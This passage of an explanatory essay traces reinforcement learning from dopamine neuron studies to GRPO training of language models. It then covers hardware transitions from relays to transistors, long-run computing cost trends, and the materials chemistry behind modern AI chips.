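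Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, looked for the same arrangement in mice by analysing a Harvard laboratory's recordings of single dopamine neurons (*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, 2020). In one task, the mice got a drop of liquid in one of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. If all the neurons shared one prediction, they should all switch from firing below their normal rate to firing above it at the same drop size. Instead, at 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired above their normal rate and 10 fired below it. Both kinds occurred in the same mouse, so this wasn't just a difference between animals. Cells that responded more strongly to better-than-predicted rewards also tended to switch at larger drop sizes, as the theory requires. In a second task, smells announced a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of reward.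 Of 31 cells, 10 responded to the 50 percent smell optimistically and 9 pessimistically. About three would have done either by chance. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar spread of predictions in neurons of the primate cortex.

Not all findings fit the prediction-error account, however. Some dopamine signals vary with the direction of an animal's movement, and *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* (2019) shows that value can't account for them. This suggests that dopamine has other functions too. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge the theory itself in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average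 to learn this, and mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so the extra trials did not speed up learning. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

In TD models, the modeller picks the learning rate α, so the theory doesn't predict this result. One could make α proportional to the time between rewards, but that would be an ad hoc fix. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which the animal learns backwards. When a reward arrives, the brain looks for the cue that came before it, and dopamine marks the likely cause.

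This dispute is still open. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards after they had learned an association. The association weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue preceded them, which the researchers took as support for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) answers that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, which would have protected the old association. The outcome matters little for AI, because TD learning solves its engineering problem whether or not mice use it. If they don't, its supposed presence in the brain would no longer count in its favour.

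### From backgammon to language models

TD learning first impressed people outside its field with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in 1992. A neural network estimated the value of positions, and backpropagation adjusted its weights to reduce the TD error. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto recalls a rough calculation that dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the time to go through them once. TD-Gammon learned only from the positions that came up in more than a million games against itself, and it got close to the level of the best human players.

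TD-Gammon evaluated the positions it could reach and moved to the one with the highest value. It had no separate policy, the field's word for a rule that picks actions. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used two kinds of network, a policy network to propose moves and a value network to evaluate positions, along with a search through possible continuations.

The same vocabulary fits language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The reward comes at the end of the answer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) used a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer to provide the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers now often use an automatic check of the final answer.

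OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that normally trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the final reward from the unfinished text. This network is often about as large as the language model. The two networks correspond to the actor and critic of 1983, on a much larger scale. If the value estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when the language model writes a faulty step, the TD error is −0.5, and training makes that step less likely.

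Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does away with the value network. The language model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely. A good step in a wrong answer gets the same penalty as the mistake that made it wrong. If all eight answers are correct, or all wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

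GRPO no longer uses a TD error. It still subtracts the expected reward from the actual reward, but the result resembles Rescorla and Wagner's *r* − *V* more than Sutton's formula, because GRPO treats the whole answer as a single event. It also estimates the expected reward afresh each time by sampling, whereas the older methods learn it. Barto describes the same use of sampling in backgammon, where averaging the results of many simulated games gives an estimate of a position's value without a table of all positions.

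An animal can't repeat a moment, so it needs stored predictions to know whether things went better than usual. A language model can answer the same prompt eight times with modest compute, so training a second large network to predict the outcome may not be worth it. This difference is a reason to be careful about using the brain as a guide here. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, took their results in mice as a sign that AI research was on the right track with distributional methods. But GRPO doesn't predict a distribution of rewards, or even learn an average.

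It has still worked well. DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025), trained with GRPO and automatic checks but no worked solutions to imitate, improved from about 16 percent to over 70 percent on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. DeepSeek used a version of GRPO again for V3.2 in December 2025, and Zhipu used one for GLM-5 in 2026. The largest American developers have published too little to show whether they keep a value function.

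Reward, policy and learning by trial and error have survived every change so far, from tables of numbers to small neural networks to transformers. They are the oldest and most general of the ideas, and Thorndike would have recognised them. The learned value estimate, on which Sutton and Barto did their most original work, has become optional when training language models.

Value networks may return. In 2025, ByteDance researchers restored one in a method called VAPO, which scored 60 percent on the AIME, compared with 50 percent for their earlier variant of GRPO on the same base model. Sampling also takes a lot of computation when one attempt takes an AI agent several hours, and a single score at the end gives little guidance about thousands of steps. Sutton and Barto built the critic for such tasks, where the outcome arrives long after the actions that caused it.

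## Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors

Between about 1940 and 1970, engineers replaced the switches inside computers three times, going from relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, and then to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Each device did the same job as the one before it, so these changes are the clearest test we have of what survives a new hardware paradigm. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, one of the first to learn from its own play, started on a computer built from vacuum tubes and continued on one built from transistors.

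A relay is an electromagnet that pulls a metal contact open or shut. In a vacuum tube, electrons cross from a heated electrode to a metal plate, and the voltage on a grid between them can stop the flow. A transistor controls a current inside a solid crystal.

### Boole's algebra and relay circuits

In 1847 the English mathematician George Boole published an algebra of logic. In the form engineers use today, each letter stands for a statement and equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. The product *AB* means "A and B", and the sum *A* + *B* means "A or B", so 1 + 1 = 1. For about ninety years, the algebra interested mainly logicians.

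Engineers had been designing the large relay networks in telephone exchanges mostly by experience. *A symbolic analysis of relay and switching circuits* (Shannon, 1940) gave them a way to calculate. Claude Shannon finished this master's thesis in August 1937 and received the degree in 1940. Current flows through two contacts in series only when A and B are both closed, and through two contacts in parallel when A or B is closed. A network of contacts therefore corresponds to a formula, and an engineer can simplify the network by simplifying the formula.

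Take a circuit from an adding machine. When we add two binary digits *A* and *B* and a carry *C* from the previous column, there is a new carry whenever at least two of the three are 1:

carry = *AB* + *AC* + *BC*

A relay circuit built directly from this formula has three parallel branches with two contacts each, or six contacts. But *C* occurs in two of the branches, and the algebra lets us take it out:

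carry = *AB* + *C*(*A* + *B*)

This circuit needs only five contacts. If *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *C* = 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 × (1 + 0) = 1, so the circuit correctly produces a carry.

The algebra requires only a device that has two clearly different states and whose output can control the next device. Tubes and transistors meet both conditions, so the same formula describes the carry circuit in a relay machine and in a modern chip. When choosing between versions of a formula, however, relay engineers wanted fewer contacts, while chip designers care more about delay, area and wiring.

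Engineers took some time to adopt Shannon's algebra. Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, found that it suited only a few situations at first, and that engineers had to combine it with other techniques and their own know-how. It became more generally useful once they had created standard situations to apply it to. Boolean algebra thus seems to have become more valuable after relays, the hardware it was first used for, had begun to be replaced.

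Without Shannon's famous thesis, designers would probably have had the method a few years later at most. Akira Nakashima, an engineer at the Japanese company NEC, published work on the theory of switching circuits in 1935 and 1936, and Victor Shestakov developed a similar theory in the Soviet Union.

### A checkers program on tubes and transistors

Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running on the tube-based IBM 701 in 1952. He recoded it for the IBM 704, also a tube machine, in 1954, added learning in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program worked.

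The program looked several moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score based on features such as the number of pieces on each side. It chose its move on the assumption that its opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the program.

Samuel's checkers program used Boole's "and" to find the available moves. Checkers uses 32 squares, so the program could store the positions of all its pieces as a row of 1s and 0s in a single 36-bit unit of the 704's memory. Samuel numbered the squares so that a step forward to the right always raised the number by 4. The program shifted a second row, which marked the empty squares, by four places and combined it with the first using "and", which kept a 1 only where both rows had one. The remaining 1s marked every piece that could make such a step. This took four instructions, however many pieces there were. Chess programs still use this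 technique.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games, with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. When a three-move search ended at a stored position, that position's score was already based on three further moves, so the program in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions, it played very good openings and recognised most winning and losing endings early, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least 20 times as many positions.

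In the second method, the program learned the weights in its scoring formula, which used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. A copy called Alpha played against a copy called Beta. After each move, Alpha adjusted its weights using a rule similar to temporal-difference learning. Beta kept its formula fixed during a game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. After 28 games the program played better than average, but its learning was unstable. Bad moves by the opponent often misled it, and newly added features gained large weights on little evidence. After Samuel made it react more cautiously to both, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6.

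By the time of *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967), Samuel's checkers program ran on an IBM 7094, which used transistors. It still looked ahead and scored positions, and it kept most of the features. The earlier move from the 701 to the 704 may have been harder for a programmer than the move to the 7094, because the 701 and 704 had different instruction sets, although both used tubes. The 7094's instruction set descended from the 704's.

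The 7094 was roughly ten times as fast as the 704, but a better search method helped much more. If the program has found a move that guarantees it a score of 2, and then finds that one reply to another move would hold it to 1, it can drop that other move without examining any more replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the final choice. With eight possible moves at each turn, Samuel calculated that looking ten moves ahead would take over 1,000 hours without pruning and about five minutes with ideal pruning. In real games, pruning could easily reduce the work by a factor of a thousand or more.

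The 1967 paper also introduced a better way of scoring positions. The old formula added up the features separately, so it couldn't account for features that are valuable only in combination. Following a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a student at MIT, Samuel divided the features into small groups and gave each group a table with a score for every combination of values. The results went into a second level of tables, and those results into a third. The program learned the entries from recorded games of checkers masters. After it had analysed about 180,000 positions, the tables rated 74 percent of the alternative moves below the master's move, compared with 63 percent for the old formula. Both figures come from the same run on the same computer, so transistors don't explain the improvement.

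Neither the new hardware nor the new methods enabled the program to invent its own features, which Samuel considered the most basic problem. He wrote in 1967 that this goal was as far off as it had been in 1959. The program still lost to the best players. In 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, though the program drew one game that he played in a hurry.

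Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, a strong player, in 1962. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work gave people the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. His combination of search and learned scores has lasted much longer than his hand-made features. AlphaGo used the same combination in 2016, with neural networks that learned their own features.

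### What happened to the tube makers

The switch to transistors was much harder for the firms that made tubes than for the people who programmed computers. To make a tube, workers sealed metal parts in glass, pumped out the air, and coated an electrode so that it would give off electrons for years. Transistor makers needed very pure crystals with precisely controlled traces of other elements, and skill with glass and vacuum seals helped little with that.

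*Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (Tushman and Anderson, 1986) distinguishes between two kinds of major technical change. A competence-enhancing change builds on what an industry's firms already know, and established firms tend to introduce it. A competence-destroying change requires new skills and tends to come from newcomers. The paper's examples of competence-destroying change include the replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors.

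Large tube makers such as General Electric and RCA started making transistors early, and they had money, laboratories and customers. But John Tilton's 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*, found that they had only about a third of the American market by 1957 and about a quarter by 1966. Firms that had never been major tube makers, such as Texas Instruments, had nearly two-thirds in both years.

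For IBM, the same change was closer to competence-enhancing. The company was the leading computer maker before and after, and its designers could keep their logic, their instruction sets and many of their customers' programs. Samuel also lost very little, because he worked with instructions rather than switches. AI researchers who relied on special-purpose computers, such as the Lisp machines of the 1980s, were more vulnerable to changes in hardware.

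AI would probably have had transistors soon even without Bell Labs, which built the first one in December 1947. Two German physicists working in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently made a similar device in 1948. Transistors did not reach computers until the mid-1950s.

### Two centuries of computing costs

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates how the cost of computation changed across these devices. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, collected data on 253 machines and methods, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured computing power relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

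Nordhaus linked several tests because no single one works for both a mechanical adding machine and a modern computer. He used addition speed for the earliest devices, formulas that also count memory and multiplication speed for mid-twentieth-century machines, and standard sets of programs for recent computers. To get the cost, he spread each machine's price over its useful life and added running costs. Linking the tests could have introduced large errors, so he checked the result by having a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct measurement and 410 billion times as fast by his index.

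Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after allowing for inflation. Nearly all of the fall came after 1945. The table converts his growth rates, which are logarithmic, into ordinary percentages:

| Period | Main devices | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | People, mechanical calculators, relays | 0.6% | 115 years |
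| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, transistors | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, microprocessors | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% | 1.1 years |

The figure for the years before 1945 is too small to distinguish from zero, and Nordhaus warns of large errors in that part of the series. He had reasonably reliable data for only 12 technologies from before 1940. Even so, the break in the mid-1940s is far too big to be a measurement error.

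### Whether progress was as smooth as it looks

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the view that computing power grows smoothly across changes of hardware, set out in essays such as Kurzweil (2001), *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In a statement published by Edge, he counts five computing paradigms in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each improves quickly and then levels off. As its limits become apparent, pressure grows to find a successor, which then continues the overall trend. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) presents an updated version of his chart and reports his claim that the computing power $1,000 buys doubled every two years across these paradigms, and every year during the most recent thirty years.

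Kurzweil expects progress to speed up gradually. The faster rates after 1945 are consistent with this, but Nordhaus found an abrupt break, then three decades of slowing progress, and then another jump. He couldn't explain the slowdown. Changes of device don't explain the pattern well either, because progress was fastest between 1985 and 1995, when microprocessors were already established. Nordhaus attributes the gains of the last three decades of his series to improvements in one basic technology.

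The trend on Kurzweil's chart looks smooth partly because of which machines it includes. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) explains that each dot is a price-performance leader of its day and that other products would fill in the space below. This makes sense for measuring the best that money could buy. But a device that stops improving drops off the chart as soon as something better appears, and devices that never took the lead aren't shown. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asks whether such trends are just a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily chosen milestones.

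A forecaster in 1955 could not have known which devices would form the curve of computing progress. Transistors had rivals, including the cryotron, a superconducting switch developed at MIT, and the parametron, a magnetic device used in several Japanese computers. IBM later worked for more than a decade on another superconducting switch, the Josephson junction, but in 1983 it gave up on using it for computers. A forecaster who had chosen one of these devices would have seen a much less smooth curve.

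Choosing only the winners doesn't fully explain why the chart kept rising. If no successor had been ready when tubes reached their limits, even a chart of leaders would have gone flat. The record is therefore some evidence that successors tend to arrive in time, but five paradigms give us only four replacements. If each replacement had an 80 percent chance of arriving in time, all four would do so 41 percent of the time, so the record is compatible with a one-in-five risk that the next one comes late.

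This problem affects Nordhaus's series less because he didn't restrict it to the leading machines, but it still leaves out devices that never became working computers.

Since 2005, many users have seen much slower progress than a chart of the leading hardware shows. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using the prices of chips instead of whole computers. For ordinary processors, the cost of computation fell by about 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3 percent a year after that. For graphics processors, it still fell by about 17 percent a year after 2015.

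A chart of the leading hardware would switch to graphics processors and show a milder slowdown, but only programs that can split their work into many parallel parts benefit from that switch. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of scientific calculations that must finish a single task quickly on an ordinary processor rose by about 15 percent a year between 2015 and 2022, possibly in part because of AI demand and pandemic shortages.

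## Materials chemistry in chip manufacture

For half a century, silicon chips became faster and cheaper without any change as drastic as the one from vacuum tubes to transistors. During that time, chipmakers replaced many of the materials in the chips and many of the chemicals used to make them. A new material can let a manufacturer print smaller transistors or build transistors that waste less current, so more arithmetic units fit on a chip and more of them can run at once without overheating. The chip then does more operations per dollar and per joule, which reduces the cost of training a given AI model and lets a developer with a fixed budget train a larger one.

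Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Developers therefore got most of the extra compute by spending more. Compute per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year, which compounds to about sixfold over five years.

### Printing with light

Chipmakers print circuits on a disc of silicon, the wafer. They coat it with photoresist, a film whose solubility changes under light, and project an image of the pattern onto it. A developing liquid washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. Etching then removes the material under the gaps, and the process starts again for the next layer. The narrowest line this can print is roughly

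width ≈ *a* · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *a* depends on the process. Shorter wavelengths give finer lines, but each new light source needs a resist that works with it.

Mercury lamps supplied light at 436 nanometres and later at 365, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Chemical amplification photoresist*. IBM wanted to print at about 250 nanometres, where the lamps were much weaker. Each photon changed at most one molecule in the resists of the 1970s, so exposures at that wavelength would have been too slow for a factory.

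Around 1980 the chemists Grant Willson, Jean Fréchet and Hiroshi Ito solved this problem at IBM's laboratory in San Jose. According to the Japan Prize Foundation, their idea was to use light only to create a catalyst, which would then set off a chain of reactions. In their "chemically amplified" resist, one ingredient releases an acid when light hits it. The other is a polymer with bulky side groups that keep it from dissolving in an alkaline developer. When the wafer is hot, an acid molecule cuts off a side group and, unchanged by the reaction, moves on to another. A single acid molecule can remove hundreds of side groups, so a weak exposure is enough.

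Ito (2008) recalls in *Rise of chemical amplification resists from laboratory curiosity to paradigm* that even people within IBM first saw the resist as a laboratory curiosity. By the mid-1980s IBM was using it to mass-produce one-megabit memory chips. A later version, for 248-nanometre light, nearly failed because patterns deteriorated if processing was delayed after exposure. The chemists found that alkaline vapours in the factory air were contaminating the surface of the film and neutralising the acid. Each lost acid molecule would have triggered hundreds of reactions. The chemists solved the problem by developing more stable resists.

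The step from idea to factory took about five years, compared with the nine that Project HINDSIGHT found for basic research aimed at an assigned problem. The chemists worked for the company that needed the resist, which probably helped. Without their resist, chipmakers might still have reached 248 nanometres, because lasers much brighter than mercury lamps became available in the 1980s, but exposures would have been slower and more expensive. Chipmakers kept using chemical amplification as they moved to 193 nanometres and, from about 2019, to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses EUV light to make Nvidia's H100 and B200.

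### Metal-oxide resists

An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nanometres, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. Random differences in where they land make line edges rough. The acid also spreads a few nanometres before it stops reacting, which matters when a line is less than ten nanometres wide.

Metal-oxide resists, which usually contain tin, absorb EUV light more strongly than chemically amplified resists and don't need an acid that spreads. In mid-2026, however, LaPedus reported in *The Latest News In Lithography* that metal-oxide resists had struggled to gain wide adoption and that chemically amplified ones were still the usual choice for EUV.

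New "high-NA" machines may give metal-oxide resists a better chance of being used. They raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the narrowest line given by the formula from 13.5 to 8.1 nanometres if *a* is 0.33. In 2024 the Belgian research centre imec printed lines of about 8 nanometres, a record at the time. imec's *High NA EUV lithography* reports that the centre used metal-oxide resist for the lines but a chemically amplified one for contact holes, the small openings through which wires reach the layer below. Chipmakers may therefore end up using both types.

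LaPedus writes that chipmakers are evaluating both types for high-NA machines, which are still rare. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, can build five high-NA machines in 2026, compared with 58 of the older EUV machines. Samsung and SK hynix, which make most of the memory in AI processors, aim to use high-NA machines in production by 2028, according to TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026).

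### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed why smaller transistors could also be faster and use less power. A transistor's gate controls the current beneath it through a thin insulator. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, to 0.7 of its former size, and reduce the voltage *V* by the same factor:

- The gate's capacitance *C*, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 0.7.
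- The energy of one switching operation, *CV*², falls to 0.7³, or 0.34.
- The transistor switches 1.43 times as fast.
- Its power, the energy per operation times the speed, falls to 0.49.
- About twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so the power of the whole chip stays the same.

The chip then does about 2.9 times as many switching operations per second without using more power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, though they didn't follow it exactly. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*, a 2016 study, reports that processors' power density grew exponentially from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s because designers raised clock speeds faster and lowered voltages more slowly than Dennard's rules called for. By the mid-2000s power limited every kind of computer, and the same study notes that voltages had essentially stopped falling.

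Two kinds of leakage ended Dennard scaling. By the early 2000s, the silicon dioxide that insulated the gate was only about 1.2 nanometres thick, roughly five layers of atoms. Electrons can cross a barrier this thin by quantum tunnelling, even when the transistor is off, and each 0.2 nanometres of further thinning raises this leakage about tenfold. Current also leaks under the gate, from the transistor's source to its drain. Engineers can't lower the operating voltage much without also lowering the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and each tenth of a volt cut from that turn-on voltage raises this second leakage at least tenfold.

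### A thicker insulator that works like a thin one

The gate's grip on the current depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to *k*/*t*. Here *t* is the insulator's thickness and *k* is its dielectric constant, a property of the material. Silicon dioxide has a *k* of 3.9. A material with a higher *k* can be thicker and still give the same capacitance, so engineers compare insulators by their equivalent thickness in silicon dioxide:

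equivalent thickness = *t* × 3.9/*k*

Insulators based on hafnium oxide have a *k* of around 20, compared with 3.9 for silicon dioxide. A film 3 nanometres thick therefore has the same capacitance as about 0.59 nanometres of silicon dioxide (3 × 3.9/20), but electrons have to tunnel through all 3 nanometres. Electrons tunnel through hafnium oxide more easily than through the same thickness of silicon dioxide, but the extra thickness more than compensates. Real gates also keep a very thin layer of silicon dioxide under the hafnium film, which adds to the equivalent thickness.

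Intel (2003) announced that it had found suitable materials, and in November 2007 it launched the first 16 processors that used them. Engineers also had to replace the silicon gate with a metal one, because a thin region of a silicon gate next to the insulator loses its charge carriers and acts like extra insulation, as Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* explains. Intel made the film by atomic layer deposition, in which alternating gases build up a material about one layer of atoms at a time. Tuomo Suntola had developed this process in Finland in the 1970s to make flat display panels.

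Intel reported that, compared with its previous generation, leakage through the gate insulator fell more than tenfold and switching power fell by about 30 percent. Semiconductor Digest also lists a fivefold reduction in source-drain leakage. But according to DV Hardware's summary of Intel's slides, designers could have either that reduction or a drive current more than 20 percent higher, but not both in full.

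Without Intel, the industry would probably have had hafnium-based transistors a year or two later. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* reports that Texas Instruments, and IBM and its partners, had committed to producing them by 2008 or 2009.

Hafnium reduced the tunnelling but didn't bring back Dennard scaling, because source-drain leakage still kept voltages from falling much. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, published in 2026, notes that switching energy still falls with each generation of chips, but only because capacitance keeps falling. In the example above, with the voltage fixed, the energy per operation falls to 0.7 times its previous value instead of 0.34 times. A chip with twice as many transistors would use about 43 percent more power, even at the same clock speed.

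Parts of the chip therefore have to stay switched off. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) explains that designers responded by adding circuits specialised for particular tasks, which do more work per joule and can be switched off when not in use. The limits of a material thus helped create demand for specialised chips.

### An insulating film from a food company

A finished chip still needs connections to the outside. Its contacts are much closer together than the wires on a circuit board, so the chip sits on a substrate with several layers of copper wiring that spread the connections out. In 1991 IBM Japan announced a method of building such substrates from alternating layers of copper and epoxy resin, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Build-up material*. These substrates replaced ceramic ones.

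Manufacturers used to apply the insulation as a liquid ink. According to Ajinomoto's *Pioneering Amino Acid Technologies in Computers*, the ink took time to apply and dry, attracted impurities and created harmful by-products. Ajinomoto is a Japanese food company best known for the seasoning monosodium glutamate, which it makes from the amino acid glutamic acid. In the 1970s it began looking for other uses of its amino-acid chemistry, including resins and coatings for electronics. In 1996 a processor maker asked it to develop an insulating film, and it produced Ajinomoto Build-up Film.

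A substrate maker presses the film onto a layer of copper wiring, hardens it with heat, drills tiny holes in it with a laser, and plates the next copper layer on top. The copper in the holes connects the layers. The film has to insulate well, stay flat and withstand repeated heating. Asia Business Daily describes its key material as a resin composite based on amino-acid chemistry, so the seasoning business mainly contributed skill in making molecules. The chemistry took over twenty years to find this use, because there was no demand for such a film until processors needed finer wiring than ink could easily provide.

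Ajinomoto's film now insulates the copper layers in the substrates of AI processors. These substrates are larger and have more layers than those of ordinary processors. TechRadar's *Japanese firm behind ubiquitous MSG is ramping up production of key material* calls the film essential for high-performance chips and reports that Ajinomoto plans to raise output by half. AI depends on the film today, but other epoxy insulators existed before it, so without Ajinomoto another chemical company would probably have developed a usable film, perhaps a few years later.

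Ajinomoto is the film's only supplier, according to Asia Business Daily, so a shortage could still delay AI chip production in the short term. Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* reported in June 2026 that the company expected to meet demand through 2030.

### Memory and packaging shortages

In today's AI processors, the chips that do the arithmetic sit next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Both rest on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very dense wiring, which rests on the substrate. TSMC calls this packaging method CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies it as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, because conventional packages can't fit enough connections between the arithmetic chips and the memory.

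Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced logic chips. A better transistor would not have relieved the shortages of packaging and memory. Another Epoch AI estimate is that memory rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic chips stayed at 13 to 14 percent. But the bottleneck can move. LaPedus wrote in mid-2026 that TSMC was struggling to meet demand for its 3-nanometre logic chips, and that memory was short as well.

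Stacking more memory is partly a materials problem. Manufacturers thin each memory chip, drill holes through it, fill the holes with copper, then join the chip to the next one with thousands of tiny connections. Thinner chips bend and crack more easily, and solder bumps take up height and can merge if placed too close together. Hybrid bonding avoids solder by joining copper pads directly, but the surfaces must be extremely flat and clean. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* argues that gains in memory performance now depend more on such packaging methods than on smaller memory cells.

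### How fast AI chips improve

Epoch AI calculated that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, weighted by sales and adjusted for inflation, rose by about 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, an increase of about 49 percent a year.

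Chip prices depend on profit margins as well as technology. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers more than twice the average performance per dollar, largely because Google pays manufacturers for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high profit margin.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 41 percent a year, and the performance per watt of each year's best chip rose by 55 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a lower figure for efficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the choice of chips and partly to the treatment of tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one step.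 They use tensor-core speed for every chip that has tensor cores, so their growth rates include the gain from adding them, while Epoch AI tracks tensor cores separately.

Number formats can distort the comparison even more. If a chip can do twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, switching formats seems to double its performance. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so its 49 percent figure excludes this gain. Nvidia has advertised a thousandfold gain from 2016 to 2024, but that figure is based on 16-bit operations for the first chip and 4-bit ones for the last.

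In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down by cause a roughly 5,000-fold increase in the speed at which a single chip can run neural networks. The figures below come from that source, and the annual rates follow from spreading each gain over 12 years.

| Cause | Gain, 2012–2024 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32× | 33% |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 23% |
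| Manufacturing process | 3× | 10% |
| Skipping zeros in the weights | 2× | 6% |
| Larger chip area | 2× | 6% |

Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction over more arithmetic. In Dally's figures for an older process, this overhead is about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5, so only about 5 percent of the total goes into arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same overhead, which raises the share to nearly 80 percent.

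Process and materials directly account for only a threefold gain in Dally's breakdown, but this understates their importance. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, while the B200 of 2024 has 208 billion on two chips, or about 15 times as many per chip. Without the extra transistors, there would have been no room for so many matrix units. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) argues that much of the benefit of specialised chips comes from making the best use of a given number of transistors. If that number stopped growing, specialisation would bring diminishing returns too.

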